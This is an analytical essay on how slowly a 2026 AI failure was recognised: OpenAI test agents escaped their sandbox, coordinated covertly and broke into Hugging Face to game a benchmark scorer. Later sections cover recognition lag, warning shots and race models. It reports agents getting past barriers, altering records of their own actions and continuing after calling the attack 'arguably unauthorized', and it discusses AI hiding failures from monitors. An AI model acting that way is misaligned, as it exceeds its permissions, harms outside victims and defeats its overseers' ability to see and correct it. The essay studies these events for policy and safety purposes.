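The length of the recognition lag depends on where it starts. The note of 12 May is a poor starting point, because an agent asking for a missing file would alarm hardly anyone. A better one is late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents online that were not supposed to be using the internet. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in about eight weeks later. By then it was too late to prevent the break-in, which OpenAI could have done only before 11 July. Once the break-in began, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

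The decision of 27 June looks like the clearest missed chance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders had already traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Pausing a test is cheap compared with grounding an airline fleet. Suppose that a pause would have cost OpenAI $100,000 in delay and idle computers, and that an escape would do $10 million of damage. A 1% chance of an escape would then have justified the pause, since the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. The on-call staff either thought the chance was lower than that or did not consider an escape at all.

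A short pause would probably not have been enough. OpenAI took the file store offline on 5 July, but the agents got out again soon after the tests resumed. OpenAI would have had to keep the tests stopped until someone understood the agents' messages.

### Why OpenAI was slow to see it

OpenAI's staff responded to what they noticed, but each time they fitted it into a familiar category. They treated it as odd behaviour in a test in late June and as an ordinary server break-in in early July. They competently applied the usual remedy for a break-in, which is to close the hole, change the passwords and rebuild the machine. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also happened to wipe the agents' message board. As in a creeping crisis, handling one episode well hid the larger problem.

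The signs were also spread among different people. One team knew in late May that agents were getting online, and the on-call staff knew in late June about the message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Like the five hospitals that each see one case, each group may have been reasonable to do little given what it knew. OpenAI later concluded that such behaviour is not neatly classed as either a "safety" or a "security" incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It was still reviewing its own handling of the early signs when it published its report.

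Some OpenAI employees had worried about exactly this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two of them emailed executives months before the incident to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the models' release on schedule. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investigation, adds that the company took no extra precautions, according to the employees. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that such complaints date back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

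The employees warned about weak monitoring in general and did not predict that agents would attack another company. Staff at any fast-growing firm probably send similar emails about risks that never materialise. Still, these employees told the people with the authority to act that OpenAI might not see a problem coming, and OpenAI did not foresee the attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which another AI model reads the agents' written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in had it been running in July. The claim is plausible, but the test is an easy one because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour. A new kind of failure might look different.

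A change to OpenAI's rules may matter more. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule greatly lowers the recognition threshold without requiring better evidence.

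### What Hugging Face could not tell

Hugging Face recognised the harm within days and was broadly right about how it was done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 recorded actions as evidence but did not know which model was behind them. It reported the matter to law enforcement.

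Hugging Face guessed that someone either had tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or was running a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Both involve a human attacker. It wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, and did not mention that a respected company's own test might have gone wrong. In Deborah Stone's terms, it told an intentional story about an inadvertent harm. That was the sensible first guess, because nearly every break-in until then had a person behind it, and the agents' actions would have looked much the same in its logs whether they came from an attack or a failed test.

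Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported later that month that the models came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Hugging Face switched to an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. It says this let it do in hours what would normally take days.

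The two companies settled the question on 20 July by comparing their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had been in touch three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

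From that point OpenAI moved fast and went public the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's. Attribution usually takes much longer after a cyberattack, and here it depended on the responsible company looking for evidence, finding it and admitting what it found. If the agents had escaped from a company that preferred to keep quiet, or had deleted the files that linked them to it, Hugging Face might still be looking for a hacker.

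### The false tip in Philadelphia

The case with the longest known lag did the least harm. On 18 July an AI model made by Anthropic submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Mitchell (2026) cites local television reporting for the date in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip's opening, "I may have information regarding this case".

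Anthropic found out in late September that one of its models had submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police more than two months earlier. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and said it would publish an account of what happened. The police announced the incident two days later, 83 days after the tip arrived. The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources, according to Bonifacic's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

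Outsiders could see this harm from the first day, because the police had the tip in their own system, but they had no reason to think a machine had written it. Police tip lines receive false information all the time, and a false tip from a model looks like one from a person. A detective who checked this one would presumably have discarded it. Only Anthropic had the records that could show where it came from, so the lag lasted until Anthropic looked at them.

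Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly because the agents did something conspicuous. If AI systems mostly cause small, ordinary-looking harms, the people affected may never report them as AI incidents. The known cases would then be a biased sample, as the disaster datasets are.

### Other companies look for cases of their own

OpenAI's admission led other companies to disclose incidents. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions Anthropic and Meta, and Google later disclosed incidents too. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. 凤凰网 notes that the companies did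 not know at the time that their models were attacking other people's computers.

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reports that some involved government websites. Most of the incidents are probably minor, since even a modest number of serious intrusions would be hard to keep quiet. The total is also weak evidence of whether incidents were becoming more common, because a company that starts searching its old records will find incidents it had missed.

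### What governments did

Officials at first said little publicly. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, but two days after OpenAI's announcement the White House's cyber office had not answered questions from The National (2026). A week later, the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. Officials may have been working privately, and an open investigation would be a good reason not to talk.

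Britain's government responded with a statement on 7 September, 48 days after OpenAI's announcement. On 19 September President Trump called fears about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a hoax. Ten days later the heads of the leading American AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

| Date in 2026 | Government step | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| June, before the incident | US executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity | Federal agencies must expand oversight; it asks for a month's access to advanced models before release |
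| 7 September | UK government statement | Nothing by itself |
| 29 September | US executive order on terminology | Federal agencies should write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | "Four layers of controls and auditing", with no legal force |
| 4 October | US Super Intelligence Force | A task force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead |

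Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump described it as "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to the incidents. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

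A separate executive order signed the same day makes "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to the announcement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force's job is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect the interests of Americans. This description does not mention the July incident.

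The June order at least concerned risk. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. Even that would probably not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Rules that apply when a company releases a model don't cover what happens before release.

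#### Whether anyone used an emergency power

As far as the public record shows, no government used an emergency power in response to any of these incidents. Accords, statements and task forces do not require one. American orders that rely on emergency economic powers normally name the National Emergencies Act and IEEPA in their opening lines, but the White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws.

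The closest thing to government compulsion was a dispute in June, before the break-in, over export controls and Fable, an Anthropic model. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* argues that because Congress had not acted on AI, all the power lay with the White House. Leaders at that month's G7 summit reportedly discussed a scheme to guarantee their countries' access to advanced models. So the American government was prepared to intervene over who could use a powerful model, but the events of July did not show whether it would intervene in how a company tests one.

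It would be unfair to call the lack of an emergency declaration simply a failure of recognition, because the break-in was over by 21 July, when the government could first have known what had happened. Hugging Face had closed the holes and rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI was already stopping its tests. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using the models involved, though it found one more version on 29 July. It stopped training the main model on 25 July. Even a minister with complete freedom to act could have ordered little except a halt at other companies, and nobody had yet shown that those companies had the same problem.

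An emergency power would have helped in June or early July, but no official anywhere is known to have been told by then that agents were getting out. Legal thresholds were irrelevant because the people who would have applied them did not have the information. It was as if the engineer in the solvent example had seen the gauge fall and never telephoned the health officer.

The incident also shows that the powers available to a government can depend on who caused the emergency. On 16 July, an official who heard that an unknown AI system had raided an American company's servers might well have suspected foreign hackers and thought IEEPA, which is limited to foreign threats, was the right tool. Five days later the source turned out to be an American company, so IEEPA would no longer have applied. If the president had frozen a foreign suspect's assets in the meantime, the order would have been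 based on a mistake.

By early December, several bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress but none had become law, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. OpenAI had held back voluntarily for a time. By the end of September it had paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 凤凰网 reports. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

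### What the incident meant

People disagree about what kind of event this was, even when they agree on the dates. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is a limited incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI-testing company Apollo Research, also saw it as a clear warning shot.

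The argument for that reading is that nobody told the agents to do any of it. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged some 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They divided the work, passed each other stolen passwords and persisted for days. OpenAI had built barriers specifically to prevent this and had patched them once, but the agents still got past them.

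Others had a more mundane explanation. Alan Woodward, a British computer-security specialist, put it down to a model doing the task it had been set. Hugging Face's detailed account in late July gave that view some support. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a potentially destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. Forlini concluded at the time that the models may not have counted what they were doing as cheating.

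Later evidence undermined that conclusion. In August METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any ExploitGym problem before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not earned. They had also worked on altering the records of their own actions. OpenAI published a passage in which an agent reasons that attacking Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized" and then weighs this against the goal of finding a solution. Whatever the agents understood, they wrote text that identified the problem and continued anyway.

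Woodward's point is still partly right, because the agents' behaviour was all connected to passing a test. There is no sign that they aimed to harm Hugging Face or to stay free. Some of them drifted from their own problems to gathering access that might be useful to the group, so "doing its task" is a rather loose description. For a government, the more important fact may be that a model does not need hostile aims to break into a company if breaking in would improve its score.

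Ordinary security failure is also part of the explanation. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, and the agents used passwords that other people had carelessly left on the public internet. According to 凤凰网, outside researchers had recently found separate flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations. A human intruder could have exploited this kind of carelessness too, and better security would have made the break-in less likely. But the July repair is evidence that poor security is not the whole explanation. OpenAI fixed the hole its security staff had found, and the agents found another about a day after the tests resumed. A conventional intruder might also try again, but would not normally be operating inside the company on computers it was paying for.

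The last view is that the companies were exaggerating, a charge discussed in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security researcher, complained that OpenAI's first statement read as if it had been written by a marketing team, not by lawyers for someone who had committed a crime. The companies do have a motive to exaggerate, since an investor could easily take a frightening model to be a valuable one. On the day of the White House accord, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks".

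OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented". Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI staff member called it a "watershed moment" at a security conference. OpenAI's possible interest in publicity is a fair reason to distrust these descriptions, but a weak reason to doubt the events. Hugging Face described an autonomous AI attack, and reported it as a crime, five days before OpenAI said anything. METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI also shut down a model it had spent heavily on, which counts against a publicity motive.

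The disagreement matters more for later measures than for the immediate response, because all but the sceptics would support stopping the tests and sealing the environment. If the cause was mainly poor security at one company, a good audit of that company is a reasonable remedy. If models of this ability will look for a way around any barrier to a high score, every developer with a comparable model has the problem, including those with better security. The later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google somewhat favour the second view, although a configuration error had let Anthropic's models out.

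### Why this incident drew attention

AI systems had done similar things before without much public notice. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model, given a broken hacking exercise, got the answer by exploiting a fault in the test's set-up. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The first case was known mostly to specialists and the second was in the news for a while, but neither led to a White House summit.

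One likely reason is that the July incident had a named victim outside OpenAI. The 2024 incident affected nobody outside the company, which described it in a long technical document released with the model. Hugging Face told the public about the July break-in before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew about it. The public and policymakers therefore learned of it at the same time, as Birkland's definition requires. Unlike with the events of May and June, OpenAI could not control the timing. It mentioned those earlier events in August, after the break-in had prompted questions.

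On 26 May the agents had already reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. That incident involved the same company and some of the same kinds of behaviour as the later one, but no outsider noticed it. It also did much less harm, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in attention was due to visibility and how much to severity. The comparison does show that what the agents did in May was not enough by itself to draw attention.

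The lack of a human culprit probably mattered too. When Chinese hackers use an AI tool, the story is about hackers, and governments have familiar responses to hackers. In July, people believed for five days that a criminal was responsible, then learned that there was none. This surprise fits the finding that events draw more attention when people can say that nobody saw them coming. Some employees had foreseen part of it, but that did not become public until the end of September.

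Repetition may explain more than any feature of the first event. Several companies admitted to similar incidents within about two months, which made July look like part of a trend, as the second air crash did in Kingdon's interviews. The Philadelphia tip suggests that the threshold for news had fallen far by October. The tip was a single false entry on a web form and wasted no police time, but it made national news on ABC and CBS, which probably would not have covered it a year earlier.

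Lucky timing seems a poor explanation. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days before the final of the football World Cup, which the United States was co-hosting. Eisensee and Strömberg's results for the Olympics suggest this should have reduced coverage. OpenAI's admission came two days after the final, which may have helped a little.

Washington was also more willing to listen than before. The June dispute over Fable had already led members of both parties to ask for more information, and Transformer reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to make testing of frontier models mandatory. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was already available to attach to a problem. The politics were less favourable. The president had called the underlying fear a hoax, and on the day of the accord he told the country that he would not "stifle" the technology.

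## Whether an AI failure could stay ambiguous until too late

An AI failure escapes fast action if the people who could act recognise it correctly only after the decisive period is over. Officials also need time to choose a measure and carry it out. Let R be the recognition lag, A the time needed to act and P the length of the decisive period, with R and P both running from the first sign of trouble. Fast action fails when

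R + A > P.

By this test, an AI failure has already stayed ambiguous until too late. Some OpenAI staff knew on about 26 May 2026 that agents were online. Counting from then, the company had 46 days to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but it took 55 days to connect its agents with the break-in. Hugging Face was able to repair the damage. People disagree about whether the same could happen with a failure that nobody could repair, and how likely that is.

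Officials can correctly recognise an emergency without fully explaining it, just as closing the wells did not require a full explanation. They might be able to disconnect a data centre without knowing what the AI systems inside were trying to do.

Official definitions of the worst case, loss of control, differ on when it begins. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments back, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An AI system that cheats on a test arguably meets the EU definition, because its user could not reliably direct it, but it does not meet the report's definition, because the user can stop it.

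The definition in the 2026 edition of the safety report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An official who used the EU definition might find a loss of control every week, while one who waited for the report's definition to apply would act after the easier remedies were gone, and possibly after the decisive period had ended.

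### Five ways to recognise a failure too late

One failure could combine several of these.

| What happens | Why recognition is slow | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm looks like an ordinary fault or a human attack | People stop at the familiar explanation | Records that link the harm to an AI system |
| The harm consists of many small events | No single event seems worth investigating | Somebody who collects the reports and counts them |
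| Only one company knows | Officials with the power to act have no information | A duty to report, a whistleblower or an outside victim |
| A company or an AI system conceals the failure | The evidence is missing or false | Evidence that the concealer does not control |
| The failure outpaces any inquiry | Nobody has time to gather evidence | A measure that officials chose in advance |

A disease designed with an AI system's help would be an extreme case of the first kind. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began and where the 1918 influenza came from. Even if investigators proved that a person had made the new virus, they would still have to show that AI had helped in a way that mattered. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversation. A careful culprit could also divide the work among several accounts, or use a downloadable model that leaves no records with any company.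 Governments would see the pandemic and respond to it, but they might leave the AI system available to others who would misuse it the same way.

Small events are easy to explain away one at a time. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote a report on loss of control for the Institute for Security and Technology, says in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that some worrying behaviours already appear in AI products and that people often dismiss them as "glitches". She expects a model to withhold information first, then mislead people, then act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. Most of the examples behind this forecast come from research settings.

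Companies have the best evidence about their own systems and the most to lose by publishing it. Switching off an AI system is more disruptive when a bank or a ministry cannot work without it, so officials need to be surer of the danger before a shutdown is worthwhile. They will also be tempted to patch the fault and carry on. An AI system that people adopt quickly could therefore become harder to stop while the evidence against it is still building up.

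A failure can unfold too fast for officials to recognize an emergency and act in time, even when everyone can see the harm. In the seven case histories above, from September 11 to COVID-19, officials took a first emergency step within a day in one case, within a month in four and within a year in five. Officials are probably faster than these cases suggest, but if they had had only a day to act, they would have been too late in six of the seven.

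### No fire alarm

The best-known argument that people will not recognise the danger in time is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment. Smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false, yet people sit still when they see smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky thinks this is because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

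Yudkowsky predicted that no sign of approaching AGI would work like this, because every sign would be open to argument. When a computer does something that once seemed to need general intelligence, people learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than they had thought. The second lesson is often larger, because the first impressive tasks that computers manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he says, people mainly learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

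Experts are also poor judges of how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Progress depends on what the best-informed team knows, so everyone else will tend to think a breakthrough is further off than it is.

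Yudkowsky added what he called the law of continued failure. An institution that has already ignored a large and obvious danger is unlikely to respond well to the next hint of it, because an institution able to do that would have acted earlier.

Yudkowsky's examples, Wright and Fermi, were wrong, but he concedes that others who said "decades" were right. The larger difficulty is that he was writing about forecasting, and it is much easier to see that an AI system has broken into a company than to judge how many breakthroughs remain before AGI. His point about forecasting mostly does not apply to AI failures, though his point about embarrassment does, since an official may fear looking hysterical in either case.

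One of his predictions has fared badly. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on ridiculing worries about extinction until very near the end. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That should have made the worry much less embarrassing to voice, without a disaster. Governments still did not treat the risk as an emergency. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, they should have done more once it eased, so cost and honest disagreement probably matter more than he allowed.

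### Loss of control without an event

Yudkowsky's argument still involves a moment when something dangerous arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that might have no such moment. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

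If AI systems did most of this work, people would be needed less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. People might keep their incomes and even grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces and what the government does. Growth would look strong and public services might improve. In a harsher version, people eventually could not afford land, energy or food.

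In this account, each AI system might do what its owner asked and nobody need hide anything, so an investigator would find no fault to trace. Kulveit and colleagues also think people could notice the problem and still fail to stop it. Companies that profited from automation would use the money to influence politics and culture, and countries that held back would fear falling behind. A government could protect incomes by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an allowance, but citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

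The decisive period in a gradual AI failure might last decades, which ought to give people more time to recognise the danger, but nobody could see the period end because the day people lost the ability to reverse course would look like the day before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a different gradual path, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Everybody would recognise that event, but by then the weakening would be hard to undo.

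In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and hardly any that make them better. Disruptive machines have provoked organised resistance before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers could. Jedlička thinks the largest disruptions may come from what people do in anticipation of advanced AI.

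This criticism is fair and makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely. It is weaker evidence that people would reverse the decline. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Protesters may also recognise a different problem from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who march about lost jobs might win a generous allowance, which would make them more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective, though they don't estimate when.

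A gradual loss would at least show up in statistics. If the share of output that goes to wages stayed near 60% while AI took over a large part of the work, the argument for such a loss would be seriously weakened. If the share fell steadily, governments could see the decline but might disagree about whether it mattered.

### Whether weaker systems would fail first

Many people who worry about AI expect limited, visible failures before any catastrophic one. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model goes to millions of users who will find its faults. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that excels at programming may misjudge how people will react and botch an attempt to escape control. A model whose developers are about to replace it might have reason to try before it is ready.

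If AI systems make ten attempts at something dangerous, and people have a 30% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they notice at least one is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If all ten come from copies of one model that are equally good at hiding, people may notice nearly all of them or none, and the chance of noticing any falls back towards 30%.

The main objection is that an AI could become good at judging its chances of taking control before it was able to succeed. It would then not try until it expected to succeed, so there would be no failed attempts to learn from. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor claimed that there is "a very narrow range" of ability between too weak to scare anybody and too clever to fail. Another replied that this might be true of taking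 over a country, but not of killing many people or frightening those who hear about it.

The reply seems right about today's systems. In 2026, several companies' models broke into outside systems while well short of any ability to take over, so AI can cause at least this kind of incident before it reaches that point. Those agents were pursuing test scores and tasks, so the incidents provide little evidence about a system that had planned to stay hidden.

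If reported incidents fell by 90% over the next two years, it would be hard to tell whether AI systems had become safer or better at hiding their failures. Companies could partly distinguish the two by planting known failures among their systems' activity and checking how many their monitors catch. If the monitors keep catching planted failures at the same rate while natural ones become rarer, it is more likely that the systems have become safer. The check is weaker for failures that the testers have not thought of.

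### Warnings that people recognise and then waste

A recognised failure may still not lead to useful action. Some writers who favour halting the most advanced AI development have listed what a warning shot would need to bring that about. It has to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public has to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody has to have a workable policy ready.

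The two requirements about blame and its consequences seem the hardest to meet together. After an AI-assisted pandemic, companies would offer AI to design vaccines and watch for new outbreaks, and after an AI cyberattack, they would offer it to defend networks. If one army won a battle with AI-controlled drones, the losing side would want them too. Each of these responses could be sensible, but none would slow the development of more powerful systems.

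A long list of requirements can make any event seem unlikely to lead to action. If seven conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be 21%. But these conditions are not independent, because a shocking event usually attracts blame and policy proposals too. Some may also be unnecessary. The condition about wanting less AI applies only to people who want a halt, so a government that only wanted to switch off one faulty system would not need to meet it.

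Sceptics' forecasts give some support to the pessimists. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. An escalation of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate only to about 0.25%. That implies a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so it would take eight independent disasters of that size to bring them past even odds. The disaster might alarm them more than this suggests, however, because they may have expected the world to respond to it and so reduce the remaining risk.

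The same sceptics would have moved their estimate further, to about 1%, if evaluators had found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A test result would therefore change their minds more than a disaster would, which is mildly encouraging because a test can take place before the decisive period ends.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a degraded information environment could leave societies less able to hear a warning than they once were.

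#### The race model

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a mathematical reason to expect warnings to fail. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Whoever deploys pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V, while the follower gets nothing (Tan also covers the case where the follower gets a share). With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each side D. The payoffs are

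leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it cancels when the rival compares the two. Leading is therefore better whenever V > I ÷ π, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. A rival will prefer to lead if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (10 + 0.2 × 1,000) ÷ 0.8 = 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where both rivals race even though the leader expects a net loss. If a warning shot convinced them that a catastrophe would cost each side 10,000, the upper figure would rise to about 2,500 and the lower one would stay at 12.5.

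A warning could even speed up the race. If one rival thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other side's has a 79% chance, and the loss from a catastrophe is set at 1,000, it would be willing to deploy for a prize worth nothing to stop the other side from going first. The more it feared a catastrophe, the more eager it would be to deploy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that holding back changes nothing because the other side will certainly deploy. If there is instead a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, in which case nobody deploys, the lower threshold becomes 37.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 and 262.5 when it is 10,000. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, and a warning that raised the estimated loss tenfold would raise the threshold sevenfold. So a warning shot could work by making each side believe that the other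 had also been frightened.

Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the feared harm exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model covers the time before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. He accepts that a warning would help if it led governments to make unsafe deployment expensive or to share the prize. That exception is important for emergency powers because Tan's model has no authority above the two rivals, which is roughly true of countries but false of companies in one country. A government that ordered all its companies to stop would remove the threat each posed to the others, though it would still face foreign rivals.

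### Leaders who fear for themselves

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks governments could act before any disaster. In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, he argues that people compare AI with the wrong cases. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a nuclear accident before acting because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so leaders who understood that would treat AI as they treat the threat of war. He points out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

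He also says that concern about AI has grown for over fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, and that smaller incidents and lost jobs could add to it. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, takes a similar view. It says the main obstacle is getting people to understand the threat, and it quotes American politicians who already voice alarm. This is more hopeful than the law of continued failure, and suggests that explanation can partly substitute for a disaster in getting people to recognize the threat.

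The nuclear example supports only half of Krueger's argument. Leaders did recognise the danger early, from physicists' calculations, but they responded by building the bomb as fast as they could because they feared that Germany would build it first. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on how to do it and built thousands of warheads. Tan's model would predict this behaviour, since each side expected the other to build.

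Fear may therefore lead to fast action without restraint. It would help most when the danger comes from a system that leaders already have, since they can switch it off without depending on a rival. Fear also requires leaders to believe in the threat. President Trump, who has called such fears a hoax, presumably does not feel personally threatened.

### What past disasters led to

Past disasters suggest when a warning leads governments to cooperate. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union led to two binding treaties within five months, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on providing help. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to no such treaties, although the American industry set up its own inspection body and the International Atomic Energy Agency later began offering safety reviews. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed borders, the agency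 already had the expertise to draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member.

The response to ozone depletion shows how much preparation can matter. Scientists suggested in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. Researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two years later. The UN had already built a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had substitutes to sell.

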